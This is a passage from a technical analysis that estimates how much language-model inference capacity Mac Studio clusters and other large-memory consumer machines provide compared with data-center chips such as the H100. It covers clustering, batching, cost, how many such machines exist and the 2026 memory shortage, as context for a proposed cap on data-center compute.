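Apple's claim of a threefold gain looks high beside these results. MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together for Faster AI Performance* reports that, according to Apple, four of the new Mac Studios run inference three times as fast as one, but doesn't name the model. A dense model could come close to a threefold gain, because reading its weights takes much longer than the fixed work. Apple's test also included Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters at eight bits each. One M5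 Ultra needs 104 milliseconds to read it, and four would need 26. Adding 22 milliseconds of fixed time to each figure would make four Macs 2.6 times as fast as one. Prefill may also gain more than decode, because the machines can share nearly all of its arithmetic. For decode with a large mixture-of-experts model, a factor of 1.5 to 2 is a safer assumption.

### Splitting by experts

Mixture-of-experts models can also be split so that each machine holds complete experts rather than a slice of every expert. Muse Spark Open has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight of them for each token. Four Macs would each hold 64 of these experts and, ideally, run two of the eight.

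The router rarely divides the work so evenly. If it picked experts at random, the busiest Mac would run an average of 3.5 experts while the other three waited for it. Four Macs would then read the experts only about 2.3 times as fast as one. Tensor parallelism avoids this imbalance, but it cuts each expert into small pieces, and chips handle small multiplications less efficiently. Both methods require the Macs to exchange data at every layer, so splitting by experts doesn't remove the communication delay. Splitting by experts works best when a cluster serves many requests at once, because differences between their choices of experts tend to even out.

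### How large a cluster can get

Large computer networks use switches, which let each machine reach all the others through a single cable. Geerling found no switch for Thunderbolt 5, so every Mac needs a separate cable to every other Mac. Four Macs need six cables, and *n* Macs need *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2. Apple told Geerling that RDMA works on all five of the Mac Studio's Thunderbolt 5 ports, which would allow six directly connected Macs with 15 cables and up to 3 TB of memory. But Geerling had seen only clusters of up to four, and Apple's claims and tests from August and October 2026 also cover no more than four.

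The port count is uncertain. In another Apple forum thread, *RDMA issue in using the thunderbolt port next to ethernet*, an M3 Ultra owner counts six ports but can't connect all of them while the Ethernet cable is plugged in.

A ring allows more machines than direct connections do, since each Mac needs cables to only two neighbors. The technical note shows how to connect five Macs with three ports each this way. The hardware can't forward data, so messages between Macs that aren't neighbors have to go through a program on each Mac in between. Each extra step adds delay, and a larger ring needs more steps.

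A model too large for four 512 GB Macs would be hard to run quickly on this hardware, and Kimi K3 already needs all four. Pipeline parallelism could spread a larger model over more machines because it tolerates delays in communication between them, but the added machines wouldn't make the model run faster for a single user.

Macs are also awkward to manage as a group. Geerling found no way to install a system update by remote command, so someone has to click through it on each machine's screen, in person or through screen sharing. The owner has to turn off automatic sleep, because a sleeping Mac can't be woken over Thunderbolt. The cables cost $70 each, and Geerling doubts the plugs would last long in many settings. These are nuisances for a hobbyist with four machines, but a company with hundreds would need special management software and staff to run it.

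### Clusters of NVIDIA and AMD machines

Four DGX Sparks match the memory of one 512 GB Mac. Together they have 1,092 GB/s of memory bandwidth, slightly less than one M5 Ultra, but three to five times its estimated arithmetic speed. They could read long prompts much faster than the Mac, but in decode they would have slightly less bandwidth and would also lose time exchanging data between machines. Geerling tested two Dell machines that use the same GB10 chip, and a single M3 Ultra with twice their combined memory was faster and more efficient.

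NVIDIA's DGX Spark would be easier than Apple's desktops to join into a cluster of more than a handful of machines. It has QSFP ports, which work with ordinary network switches, so the cluster doesn't need a cable between every pair of machines. Geerling would like Apple to add such ports for the same reason.

Owners of AMD machines have had to write much of the software themselves. Hellas connected two Strix Halo desktops over Thunderbolt and measured a delay of about 7 microseconds and a speed of about 48 gigabits per second. *How come no one seems to have tried using Thunderbolt*, a thread on the computer maker Framework's forum, mentions OdinLink-Five, an add-on that lets AMD graphics processors exchange data directly over Thunderbolt 5. These projects suggest that the low delay doesn't depend on special Apple hardware.

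Clusters that mix different kinds of computers are less developed. Hellas connected a MacBook to a Linux computer and ran one model across both, but the test didn't show that this is useful. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the pair generated about 9 tokens per second, far fewer than the MacBook could manage alone.

### Prefill on one machine and decode on another

Two different machines can also share a request by taking one stage each. EXO Labs published timings for Llama 3.1 8B using a DGX Spark for prefill and an M3 Ultra for decode, with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an output of 32.

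| Setup | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark alone | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| M3 Ultra alone | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| Both | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

The DGX Spark and the Mac together were 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone. To continue from the prompt, the Mac needs the KV cache, which is about 1.1 GB for this model and prompt. Sending it over the 10-gigabit link takes about 0.9 seconds, but the DGX Spark sends each layer's part while still processing the prompt, so the transfer adds no visible delay.

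The gain looks larger than it usually would be because the answer is short. At the same speeds, the Mac alone would need 32 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer, and the pair would need 28. The method mainly helps with long prompts and short answers, such as when an agent reads a whole file and then writes one command.

The M5 Ultra removes most of the reason for this pairing, because its estimated arithmetic speed is about the same as the DGX Spark's. Having the Spark process the prompt would save little time on a single request, though it could free the Mac to write answers to other requests in the meantime.

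### What clustering adds to total capacity

Clustering machines to run a model that fits on one of them gives a single user faster answers, but it lowers the machines' combined output compared with each serving its own user. Four 512 GB M3 Ultras, each running its own copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, would generate about 84 tokens per second in total, or about 21 per user. Geerling's cluster generated 32.5 for one user. Estimates of total inference capacity should therefore count such machines separately and add nothing for clustering.

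When a model doesn't fit on one machine, the whole cluster is the unit to count. Four M5 Ultras running Muse Spark Open generate about 37 tokens per second for one user, or about 9 per machine. Batching and pipeline parallelism would probably both raise the total with many users, but neither Geerling nor Weinbach reports a test with several users at once.

At current prices, few people would build a cluster to save money. Running continuously at 36.73 tokens per second, four Macs generate about 3.2 million tokens a day. Fernandez found hosting companies charging $4.25 per million output tokens for the same model, which makes a day's output worth about $13. Voorhees puts the price of a 256 GB M5 Ultra at over $11,000. Four of them have enough memory for the model and would take about nine years to pay for themselves. This calculation leaves out electricity, the value of processing input tokens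 and any gain from batching. A cap that made data-center inference scarce would raise its price and shorten the payback time.

People who already own the machines don't face that cost. Weinbach points out that hardly anyone needs four Mac Studios, but that an engineering team or a video production company may well have four people with one each. They could join their machines when they need a larger model. Four 256 GB Macs can hold models that no single 512 GB Mac can, so counting only the 512 GB version would miss many of the machines that could run the largest models. But four M5 Ultras together have only about half the arithmetic speed of one H100, far below the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

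## Converting one machine into data-center chips

A 512 GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio counts as anywhere from six H100s to a small fraction of one, depending on the measure. Memory capacity gives the highest number and token output the lowest, at least when both machines serve a large model to many users. A cap meant to limit how many AI systems are at work should use token output, but hardware specifications are much easier to find.

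### The three hardware measures

NVIDIA's B200, the successor to the H100 generation, reads memory at about 8 TB/s and does about 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The table compares the Mac with the H100 and the B200.

| Measure | M5 Ultra, 512 GB | H100 | Mac in H100s | Mac in B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 512 GB | 80 GB | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 0.37 | 0.15 |
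| 16-bit arithmetic | 110–140 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 0.11–0.14 | 0.05–0.06 |

The Mac's peak arithmetic speed is an estimate from Apple's comparisons with older chips and from tests of smaller ones. In an owner's test, a 64-core M5 Ultra running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed a 128,000-token prompt at 2,051 tokens per second. If that model has 13 billion active parameters, like V4-Flash, the chip reached about 53 TFLOP/s, roughly half its estimated peak. An 80-core chip would reach about 67 TFLOP/s at the same efficiency.

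The gap is wider in the low-precision formats that data-center operators now prefer. According to the forum thread *Apple A19/M5 GPU Neural Accelerators*, Apple's matrix units can't do arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), while NVIDIA's do it at twice their 16-bit rate. A Mac has to convert FP8 weights to another format, and if it converts them to 16 bits, its arithmetic speed is 6 to 7% of an H100's. Apple's units do handle 8-bit integers at nearly twice their 16-bit rate, so a program that uses those can avoid most of this loss.

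None of the three measures gives a machine's token output. Memory capacity determines which models fit, and bandwidth mostly determines the speed for one user. At very low precision, however, Benazir and Lin (2025) found in *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* that unpacking the compressed weights took so much arithmetic that bandwidth no longer limited older Macs, and a 2-bit model could run faster than a 1-bit one.

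### How output grows with the number of requests

Batching changes the comparison because one read of the weights can serve many requests. With a dense model, output rises almost in proportion to the number of requests until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. At four bits per weight, that happens at

requests = 0.54 bytes × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 operations × memory bandwidth),

which is 25 to 30 requests on an M5 Ultra and about 80 on an H100, leaving out the KV cache. Beyond that, only arithmetic speed counts, and the Mac is worth 0.11 to 0.14 of an H100.

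Batching works differently in mixture-of-experts models because each request needs its own experts. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have 256 experts in most layers, and the router picks eight of them for each token. If it picked at random, one token would need 3 percent of the experts, 16 tokens would need 40 percent and 64 would need 87 percent. The first few requests in a batch therefore use mostly different experts, and the chip has to read more weights for each one. Additional requests add little reading only once the chip is already reading nearly every expert.

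The next table shows the resulting limits for DeepSeek-R1 at four bits on one Mac and on a server with eight H100s. Each request has 5,000 tokens, which take up 0.35 GB of cache.

| Requests at once | Read for each round of tokens | Mac, total tokens/s | Mac, per request | Eight H100s, total tokens/s | Eight H100s, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 GB | 60 | 60 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 53 GB | 93 | 23 | 2,000 | 510 |
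| 16 | 155 GB | 126 | 8 | 2,800 | 170 |
| 64 | 338 GB | 232 | 4 | 5,100 | 79 |
| 256 | 452 GB | 696 | 3 | 15,200 | 59 |
| 512 | 542 GB | too large | – | 25,300 | 49 |

The estimates in the server's first few rows are far too high because they leave out the delay when chips exchange results. That delay matters less in large batches, where each round takes longer.

Serving 16 requests at once only doubles the Mac's total output. Going from 16 to 256 raises it more than fivefold, but each user then gets fewer than three tokens per second, which is slower than people read. At 256 requests, the Mac has nearly run out of memory. The arithmetic for each round, including attention to earlier text, would take about 290 to 370 milliseconds, and reading the data from memory takes 368. The Mac therefore reaches its limits on memory capacity, computation and memory bandwidth at about the same number of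 requests.

The server runs out of memory too, somewhat above 512 requests, but each user still gets almost 50 tokens per second. Its advantage is that its eight chips split one copy of the model, so each reads only an eighth of it, while the Mac has to read the whole copy.

Large operators spread the model over even more chips. DeepSeek ran decode for V3 and R1 on groups of 18 servers, or 144 chips. Each chip held only a few experts per layer, which left most of its memory for many users' caches. Home users can't easily copy this, because the Thunderbolt connections between Macs are too slow and hardly anyone has connected more than four.

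### Measured batching on Macs

Tests on real Macs have used much smaller models, and the gains vary a lot. Barrios measured gains of 3.7 and 2.6 times with sixteen requests on an M4 Max, using the program vllm-mlx. Barrios also claims a gain of 4.3 times in the paper's summary, but doesn't say which model achieved it.

*SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine inference programs on an M5 Pro with 64 GB of memory. The tests used short chat prompts and longer agent prompts, which averaged about 4,300 tokens and asked for replies of at most 256 tokens. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that Barrios also used, vllm-mlx became slower as the number of requests rose. The two studies used different chips, prompts and precision, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a buyer can't count on the gain that Barrios measured.

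Another program, vllm-metal, did best in these tests. The table compares it with the NVIDIA version of vLLM on a DGX Spark.

| Model and prompts | Requests | M5 Pro, tokens/s | Gain | DGX Spark, tokens/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion, chat | 1 → 16 | 101 → 456 | 4.5× | 94 → 681 | 7.2× |
| Gemma 4 E4B, chat | 1 → 16 | 24 → 152 | 6.3× | 17 → 239 | 13.9× |
| Gemma 4 E4B, agent | 1 → 16 | 21 → 64 | 3.0× | 16 → 226 | 14.1× |
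| Qwen3.8, 27 billion, agent | 1 → 4 | 3.9 → 5.2 | 1.3× | – | – |

With Gemma, a small model from Google, the Mac was faster for one user and the DGX Spark was faster for sixteen. This would be expected from their hardware, since the Spark has several times the M5 Pro's arithmetic speed but slightly less memory bandwidth. Better software probably also helps the Spark, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their comparison can't separate the effects of hardware from those of software.

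The 27-billion-parameter model gained so little because the Mac spent most of its time reading prompts. With a single request, it took about 8 seconds to produce the first token and about a tenth of a second for each token after that. At 3.9 tokens per second overall, the replies must have averaged roughly 50 tokens, or 5 seconds of writing. Reading a prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so batching can't speed it up much. Even if writing took no time, output would rise by only about 65 percent. A faster chip such as the M5 Ultra would shorten both stages, but its value for agents that read much and write little would still depend on its arithmetic speed.

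Many programs also handled simultaneous requests badly. MLX's text generator finished only 2 of 100 agent requests when sixteen ran at once. It pads every prompt in a batch to the length of the longest. In one demonstration with prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens, 61 percent of the work was spent on padding, and a Mac with 32 GB took 2.5 times as long as it did running the prompts one after another. A Mac with 64 GB showed almost no slowdown. BaseRT, the program by Waschkowski and colleagues, doesn't batch requests at all.

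A Mac with only one owner can still benefit from batching. Zhang and colleagues note that one coding agent can send 4 to 16 requests at once, for example when it splits a task into parts.

### How many Macs match one data-center chip

DeepSeek has published unusually complete figures for its own V3 and R1 service over one day in late February 2025, and they make a fairer comparison than a benchmark run. The company used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The servers received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. Of the tokens received, 342 billion were already in a cache, and the servers had to process the other 266 billion.

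On average, each chip therefore generated 1,072 tokens per second and processed about 1.6 new prompt tokens for each token it generated. The decode-only servers each generated about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip. The per-server rate is a little under 60 percent of the table's limit for eight H100s, even though DeepSeek mostly used eight-bit weights. The M3 Ultra, running R1 for one user, reached a similar share of its own limit, 40 to 50 percent.

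To estimate what a 512 GB M5 Ultra would do with the same mix of reading and writing, suppose that it writes 27 tokens per second for a single request, near the middle of the 25 to 30 that the M3 Ultra's results imply, and reaches half of its decode limit with larger batches. At 67 TFLOP/s it reads about 900 prompt tokens per second, so processing 1.6 of them adds just under 2 milliseconds to each token it writes. The result then depends mainly on how many requests it serves at once:

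| How the Mac is used | Decode speed, total | Output including prompt reading | Macs to match one H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 27 tokens/s | 26 tokens/s | about 40 |
| 12 requests, each at about reading speed | 59 | 54 | about 20 |
| 256 requests, each at 1 to 2 tokens/s | 348 | 216 | about 5 |

A central estimate is that 20 Macs produce as many tokens as one H100-class chip, with a range of 5 to 40. One Mac is then equivalent to about 0.05 of an H100, which is lower than the ratio from any of the three hardware measures. Most drafts of a cap count by arithmetic speed, which would equate 7 to 9 Macs with one H100 and overstate how many tokens Macs can produce with a model of this size.

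The low end of the range requires work that can wait, such as summarizing a large collection of documents overnight. It also requires software that can handle hundreds of requests at once on a Mac, but the largest batches tested by Barrios and by Zhang and colleagues had sixteen requests. The high end applies when only one person is using the machine. DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22 tokens per second, and a Mac could give that speed to only one or two people at a time.

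Serving software has improved since February 2025, so an H100 probably produces more now. In May 2025, the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, reported about 22,300 output tokens per second from a server with eight H100s running decode for DeepSeek's model, 50 percent more than DeepSeek's own average. That increase would raise the central estimate from 20 Macs to 30. But SGLang's figure comes from a benchmark at full load, while DeepSeek's comes from serving customers whose demand varied. Mac programs have improved as well. Multi-token prediction, for instance, could raise single-user speed, although it helps less when the machine is already handling many requests.

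Newer data-center chips widen the gap. In September 2025, SGLang's developers reported that each chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system, from the same generation as the B200, processed prompts 3.8 times as fast as an H100 and generated tokens 4.8 times as fast. For DeepSeek's mix of the two tasks, that is about 4.4 times the output, so one such chip would match roughly 90 Macs (range about 20 to 180). These chips were at least a year old by late 2026, so matching the newest ones would probably take even more Macs.

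The ratios apply to R1 and similar models. A smaller model leaves more of the Mac's memory free for caches, and its experts take less time to read, so the Mac can serve more people at a comfortable speed. The data-center chip also benefits from a smaller model. An analyst who expects most home users to run models such as V4-Flash would need to repeat the calculation for those models instead of reusing the figure of 20.

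### Cost and electricity

Benazir and Lin estimated the hourly cost of a machine by dividing its purchase price by the hours in two years. A 192 GB M2 Ultra Mac Studio at $6,599 came to $0.38 per hour. A workstation with two NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards, which have 96 GB together, cost $11,658, or $0.67 per hour. They found that the Mac became better value as the model grew, because the largest models didn't fit on the cards. But they assumed one user at a time and left out data-center chips as too expensive for personal use. Their result is therefore of little use for judging a cap, which would make people choose between home machines and data centers.

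Current Macs cost more. Tom's Hardware tested a 256 GB M5 Ultra with 4 TB of storage that cost $12,299, or $0.70 per hour over two years. MacStories expected the 512 GB version to cost more than $20,000, so the table uses $20,000, or $1.14 per hour. The table is also based on the assumption that the machine runs constantly and draws 270 watts, the maximum for an M3 Ultra. For the H800, the table uses the rent of $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed and the 625 watts per chip that Yuan and Long's estimate implies for an H100 server.

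| Setup, DeepSeek-R1 or V3 | Hardware cost per million output tokens | Electricity per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mac, one request at a time | $12 | 2.9 kWh |
| Mac, 12 requests | $6 | 1.4 kWh |
| Mac, 256 requests | $1.50 | 0.35 kWh |
| H800 in DeepSeek's service | $0.52 | 0.16 kWh |

In the central case, each token costs about eleven times as much on the Mac as on the H800 and takes about nine times as much electricity. Electricity is a small part of the Mac's cost, about 20 cents per million tokens at 15 cents per kWh. The H800's rent normally covers power and the building, so the cost comparison slightly favors the Mac. The H800's electricity figure leaves out cooling, which favors the H800 in the electricity comparison.

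The Mac may draw less power when serving one person than the figure used in the table, because its arithmetic units are mostly idle. The four Macs in Weinbach's cluster drew about 110 watts each. At that power, a million tokens would take 1.2 kWh instead of 2.9, which is still about seven times as much as DeepSeek's service uses.

*GreenBench* comes to the opposite conclusion, that a Mac with an M4 Pro uses 30 to 40 times less energy per token than data-center chips. That result isn't reliable. The paper estimates the whole computer's power at 10 watts instead of measuring it, and it compares the Mac with an H100 serving a single user. Its speeds also look too high. It reports 97 tokens per second for a 4.7 GB model, which would require reading about 455 GB/s from memory, but the M4 Pro can read only 273 GB/s.

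### When a Mac is the better choice

A Mac makes the most sense for one person or a small team that wants a very large model to themselves, available all day. Six H100s have less memory than one 512 GB Mac, and operators usually rent them out in servers of eight. At $2 per chip-hour, such a server costs $16 per hour, 14 times as much as the Mac. To match the Mac's $12 per million tokens, the server would have to generate about 360 tokens per second, enough for about 17 simultaneous users at the speed DeepSeek's customers got. A company with only three or four users would pay for a lot of capacity it couldn't use.

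Renting is cheaper for someone who needs the model only briefly. The Mac costs about $27 a day whether or not anyone uses it, enough to rent the whole server for 1.7 hours. Sharing a public service is cheaper still, because the operator fills the server with other customers' requests. Viticci, who likes the M5 Ultra very much, concedes that the same money would buy several years of the most expensive Anthropic subscription, with better performance and money left over. Viticci's reasons to run models at home anyway include privacy and fun.

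Under a strict cap, data-center prices would rise, but the number of tokens each machine can produce would stay the same. A Mac that costs eleven times as much per token is a poor investment today but would break even if the price of data-center inference rose elevenfold. Buyers who couldn't get data-center access at any price might accept an even higher cost per token.

The ratio of 20 Macs to one H100 also assumes that the Macs run 24 hours a day. Each of DeepSeek's chips generated about 93 million tokens a day. A Mac owner who asks 30 questions a day and gets short answers uses about 60,000 tokens, so it would take more than 1,500 such owners to match one chip.

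## Counting the machines and how many more could be made

Nobody publishes the number of computers with 128 GB or more of unified memory, so analysts have to estimate it from total shipments, surveys of which models people buy, and guesses about how much memory they choose. A central estimate is 500,000 machines, which together generate about as many tokens as 25,000 H100s, or roughly 0.05 percent of the world's data-center AI capacity. A severe cap on data-center chips would raise that share, but the share would stay small unless manufacturers built millions more of these machines.

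### How many Macs Apple sells

Apple shipped about 67 million Macs between the start of 2024 and September 2026, based on research firms' estimates. Apple reports its revenue from Macs but not how many it sells. The research firm IDC counted 23.0 million Macs in 2024 and 25.6 million in 2025, according to *Mac Shipments Were Flat at the End of 2025* (2026). For January to March 2026, Bouchard and Ngatia (2026) report IDC's count of 6.2 million in *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence*. 9to5Mac reports that Apple had 9.9 percent of the 68.2 million PCs shipped from April to June, which is about 6.75 million Macs. For July to September, IT之家's *IDC报告2026Q3全球PC出货量* (2026) lists 5.9 million.

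These counts could be off by 15 percent or so. Omdia, a rival of IDC, counted 6.8 million Macs in July to September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s Mac increases share of worldwide personal computer market to 11.7%* (2026). Both firms found that shipments fell 11 percent from a year earlier, but Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that Apple sold a record number of Macs in the fiscal year ending that September (Six Colors' *He admit it!*, 2026). Both can be true, because with the 7.1 million Macs that MacTech (2026) gives for the last quarter of 2025, IDC's estimates add up to about 26 million for the fiscal year, around 1 percent more than the year before.

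### How many have enough memory

The only estimates of the Mac Studio's share of Mac sales come from Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP), a small research firm. An estimate reported in 2025 put the Mac Studio at 0.5 percent and the Mac mini at 1 percent (MacDailyNews, 2025). In September 2026, CIRP estimated that the two together made up about 2 percent, mostly Mac minis (Apple World Today, 2026). If the Mac Studio's share is 0.5 to 1 percent, Apple would sell 130,000 to 260,000 of them a year.

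CIRP's breakdown of Mac sales by model may be wrong. An earlier CIRP report gave the Mac Pro, an expensive desktop, 9 percent of sales and the Mac Studio 1 percent. Writers at Cult of Mac doubted this because Apple hadn't updated the Mac Pro for years. In the 2025 breakdown, the Mac Pro still outsold the Mac Studio six to one. If some of the buyers CIRP counted under the Mac Pro had bought a Mac Studio, the Mac Studio's share could be closer to 2 percent.

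Laptops may matter as much as desktops. Apple sells the MacBook Pro with up to 128 GB of memory, and CIRP puts that line at 53 percent of Mac sales. MacDailyNews describes the 53 percent as a share of laptop sales, but the shares of the two laptop lines add up to 86 percent, which is the laptop share of all Mac sales, so the 53 percent must also be a share of all Macs. At that share, Apple would have sold about 36 million MacBook Pros since the start of 2024. Even if only one buyer in 200 chose 128 GB, that would be 180,000 machines.

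The share of buyers who choose 128 GB or more is a guess for both lines, as are sales of machines with NVIDIA's GB10 chip and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395. For a rough sense of scale, IDC counted about 57 million PCs shipped by other companies from July to September 2026. If one in 2,000 was a 128 GB machine with one of these chips, they shipped 28,000 such machines that quarter, a rate of about 120,000 in a little over a year.

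| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macs shipped since the start of 2024 | 67 million | 67 million | 67 million | IDC's estimates |
| Mac Studio's share | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | CIRP, adjusted upward |
| Mac Studios with 128 GB or more | 15% | 30% | 50% | guess |
| – number | 50,000 | 200,000 | 670,000 | |
| MacBook Pros with 128 GB | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | guess |
| – number | 70,000 | 180,000 | 540,000 | |
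| GB10 and AMD machines | 30,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 | guess |
| Total | 150,000 | 500,000 | 1.8 million | |

The table leaves out Macs from 2022 and 2023. Some of those have 128 or 192 GB, but they are slower, and far fewer people bought a Mac to run language models then.

Apple's Mac revenue provides a rough check on the high case, which implies about 110,000 large-memory Macs per quarter. At an assumed average price of $6,000, they would bring in $660 million, or 6 percent of Apple's $10.8 billion in Mac revenue for July to September 2026. The central case would be about 2 percent. The revenue figure doesn't rule out the high case, but it gives it little support. Apple named the MacBook Pro and the cheap MacBook Neo as the main reasons for the growth in Mac revenue.

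### What AI users have done to demand

In July 2026 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors that customers were using the Mac mini for AI agents and "deploying clusters of Mac Studio systems" to run the largest models, according to notes on the call by MacDailyNews (2026). Mac revenue for that quarter rose 29 percent to $10.4 billion despite what Cook called significant supply constraints.

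Neither Cook nor Ternus said how many customers bought Macs for AI, and the number can't be worked out from revenue growth. As Six Colors points out, Apple has raised prices, so some of the growth came from charging more per machine rather than selling more machines. By IDC's count, average revenue per Mac rose from about $1,300 in July to September 2025 to $1,830 a year later. Large-memory models probably account for a little of that rise, but price increases and the popularity of the MacBook Pro probably account for much more.

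AppleInsider's *Why AI is driving demand for Mac mini and Mac Studio* (2026) disputes that AI demand explains the Mac shortage, but agrees that AI gives businesses good reasons to buy Macs. The cause matters for estimating how many machines exist, because long waiting times don't show high demand if the shortage came mainly from a lack of memory chips.

### The stock in data-center chips

One 512 GB M5 Ultra generates about 1/20 as many tokens as an H100-class chip when both serve a large model, with a range of 1/40 to 1/5. Applying those ratios to the stock gives

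- low: 150,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 4,000 H100s
- central: 500,000 ÷ 20 = 25,000 H100s
- high: 1.8 million ÷ 5 = 360,000 H100s.

The calculation overstates what the consumer machines could do. Most of them are slower than an M5 Ultra, and those with 128 GB can't hold DeepSeek-R1, the model on which the ratio is based. The calculation also counts every machine as running all day. If only one in ten did, the central case would fall to the equivalent of 2,500 H100s. The high case is closer to an upper limit than to a likely outcome, because it combines the largest stock with the best ratio, which requires each machine to handle hundreds of requests at once.

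Even the upper limit is less computing power than one large AI company has. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 40 to 100 times the central estimate for all these consumer machines.

### World capacity and the consumer share

Epoch AI's latest published total for the world's AI chips is more than 15 million H100-equivalents, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The total covers chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates it to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of this capacity at the end of 2025.

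The total is surely much higher by now. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Eleven months of growth at that rate would bring 15 million to about 45 million. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher starting point, 21.3 million at the end of 2025, which would now be about 64 million at the same rate. Cuofano's figure of 2.5 million for early 2024 implies nearly the same growth rate as Emberson's. The estimates below use 50 million for December 2026, but shortages of memory and electricity may have slowed growth this year, which would make the true number lower.

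The consumer share of total capacity is

consumer share = C ÷ (C + r × D),

where C is the capacity of the consumer machines, D is today's data-center capacity and r is the fraction that a cap leaves in place. A freeze means r = 1, halving means r = 0.5, and a cut of 90 percent means r = 0.1.

| | Data-center capacity left | Low (4,000) | Central (25,000) | High (360,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 50 million | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
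| Halved | 25 million | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Cut by 90% | 5 million | 0.08% | 0.5% | 6.7% |

As long as C is small compared with the remaining data-center capacity, the share rises almost in proportion to the cut, so a tenfold cut makes it about ten times as large. Uncertainty about the machines matters far more than uncertainty about the data centers, because the high case for C is 90 times the low case, while the two projections of world capacity differ by less than half.

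Two corrections to this calculation roughly cancel. Epoch AI counts chips by arithmetic speed, but the newest ones generate nearly twice as many tokens as expected from that speed, so the consumer share of token output is lower than calculated. Companies also use part of their data-center capacity for training. If only half of it served inference, the consumer share of inference would be about twice as high.

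The formula also gives the number of machines needed for a given share. For consumer machines to supply 10 percent of the total after a 90 percent cut, C would have to be about 560,000 H100s. At 20 M5 Ultras per H100, that is 11 million machines, or more than 40 percent of the number of computers Apple sells in a year. Under a freeze at today's level, the same share would take 110 million M5 Ultras.

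Ordinary Macs could add more capacity than the large ones, but only for small models. A typical recent Mac does perhaps 5 TFLOP/s, about 1/200 the speed of an H100. All 67 million Macs sold since the start of 2024 would then together have the arithmetic speed of about 335,000 H100s, 13 times the central estimate for large-memory machines. Most have too little memory to run a model of more than about 30 billion parameters, and many can run only much smaller ones. An analyst concerned with the number of AI systems running, rather than with the most capable open models, would also have to count ordinary Macs and gaming PCs.

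### How the 2026 memory shortage cut supply

Desktops sold mainly for their large memory were among the first machines to become scarce in 2026, as data centers bought as many chips as they could. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes the PC industry's supply constraints and higher prices to the construction of AI data centers. Omdia estimates that memory and solid-state drives have gone from about 15 percent of a PC's cost to nearly 40 percent, after their prices rose more than fourfold.

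Apple withdrew the 512 GB Mac Studio in early March. MacRumors (2026) reported the withdrawal on 5 March and said the upgrade to 512 GB had cost $4,000. AppleInsider confirmed it and found that the price of upgrading from 96 GB to 256 GB had risen by $400. Buyers of the 256 GB machine had to wait until May, while the basic version shipped within days.

Demand rose at the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, became very popular in early 2026, and that delivery times went from six days to six weeks as enthusiasts bought small computers with a lot of memory. At the end of April, Cook told investors that supply of the Mac mini and Mac Studio might take "several months" to meet demand (Fortune, 2026). He partly blamed people running AI tools locally, according to Ars Technica's *Apple may take "several months" to catch up* (2026).

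TechRepublic's *Mac Studio, Mac mini Buyers Are Losing Options Amid AI Demand* reports that Apple then dropped the 256 GB Mac Studio, and that some of the remaining models took 9 to 10 weeks to arrive. By May the Mac Studio's maximum memory was 96 GB, according to Tom's Hardware, and the Mac mini's had fallen from 64 to 48 GB. For several months nobody could order a new Mac desktop that could hold even a 200-billion-parameter model at four bits.

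Apple brought back the large memory options with the M5 Ultra, at much higher prices. The 512 GB version went on sale on 28 October for $22,299 (Miller 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). The same machine with 96 GB costs $6,799, so the extra memory adds $15,500.

| 2026 | Largest Mac Studio on sale | Price of that much memory, over 96 GB | Price per extra gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
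| Until early March | 512 GB | $4,000 | $9.60 |
| From 5 March | 256 GB | $2,000 | $12.50 |
| May | 96 GB | – | – |
| From 28 October | 512 GB | $15,500 | $37 |

Apple now charges nearly four times as much per gigabyte as it did in early March, close to the increase Omdia reports for PC makers' costs. The higher price seems to have rationed supply. In spring Apple couldn't offer a 512 GB machine at all, but buyers who ordered on the first day could expect one in four to six weeks, in late November or early December.

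Pandey (2026) points out in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* that two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB. The pair has the same total memory and two processors instead of one, so it is the better purchase for someone who wants as many tokens as possible from models that fit in 256 GB. The 512 GB version makes sense mainly for models that would otherwise have to be split between two computers.

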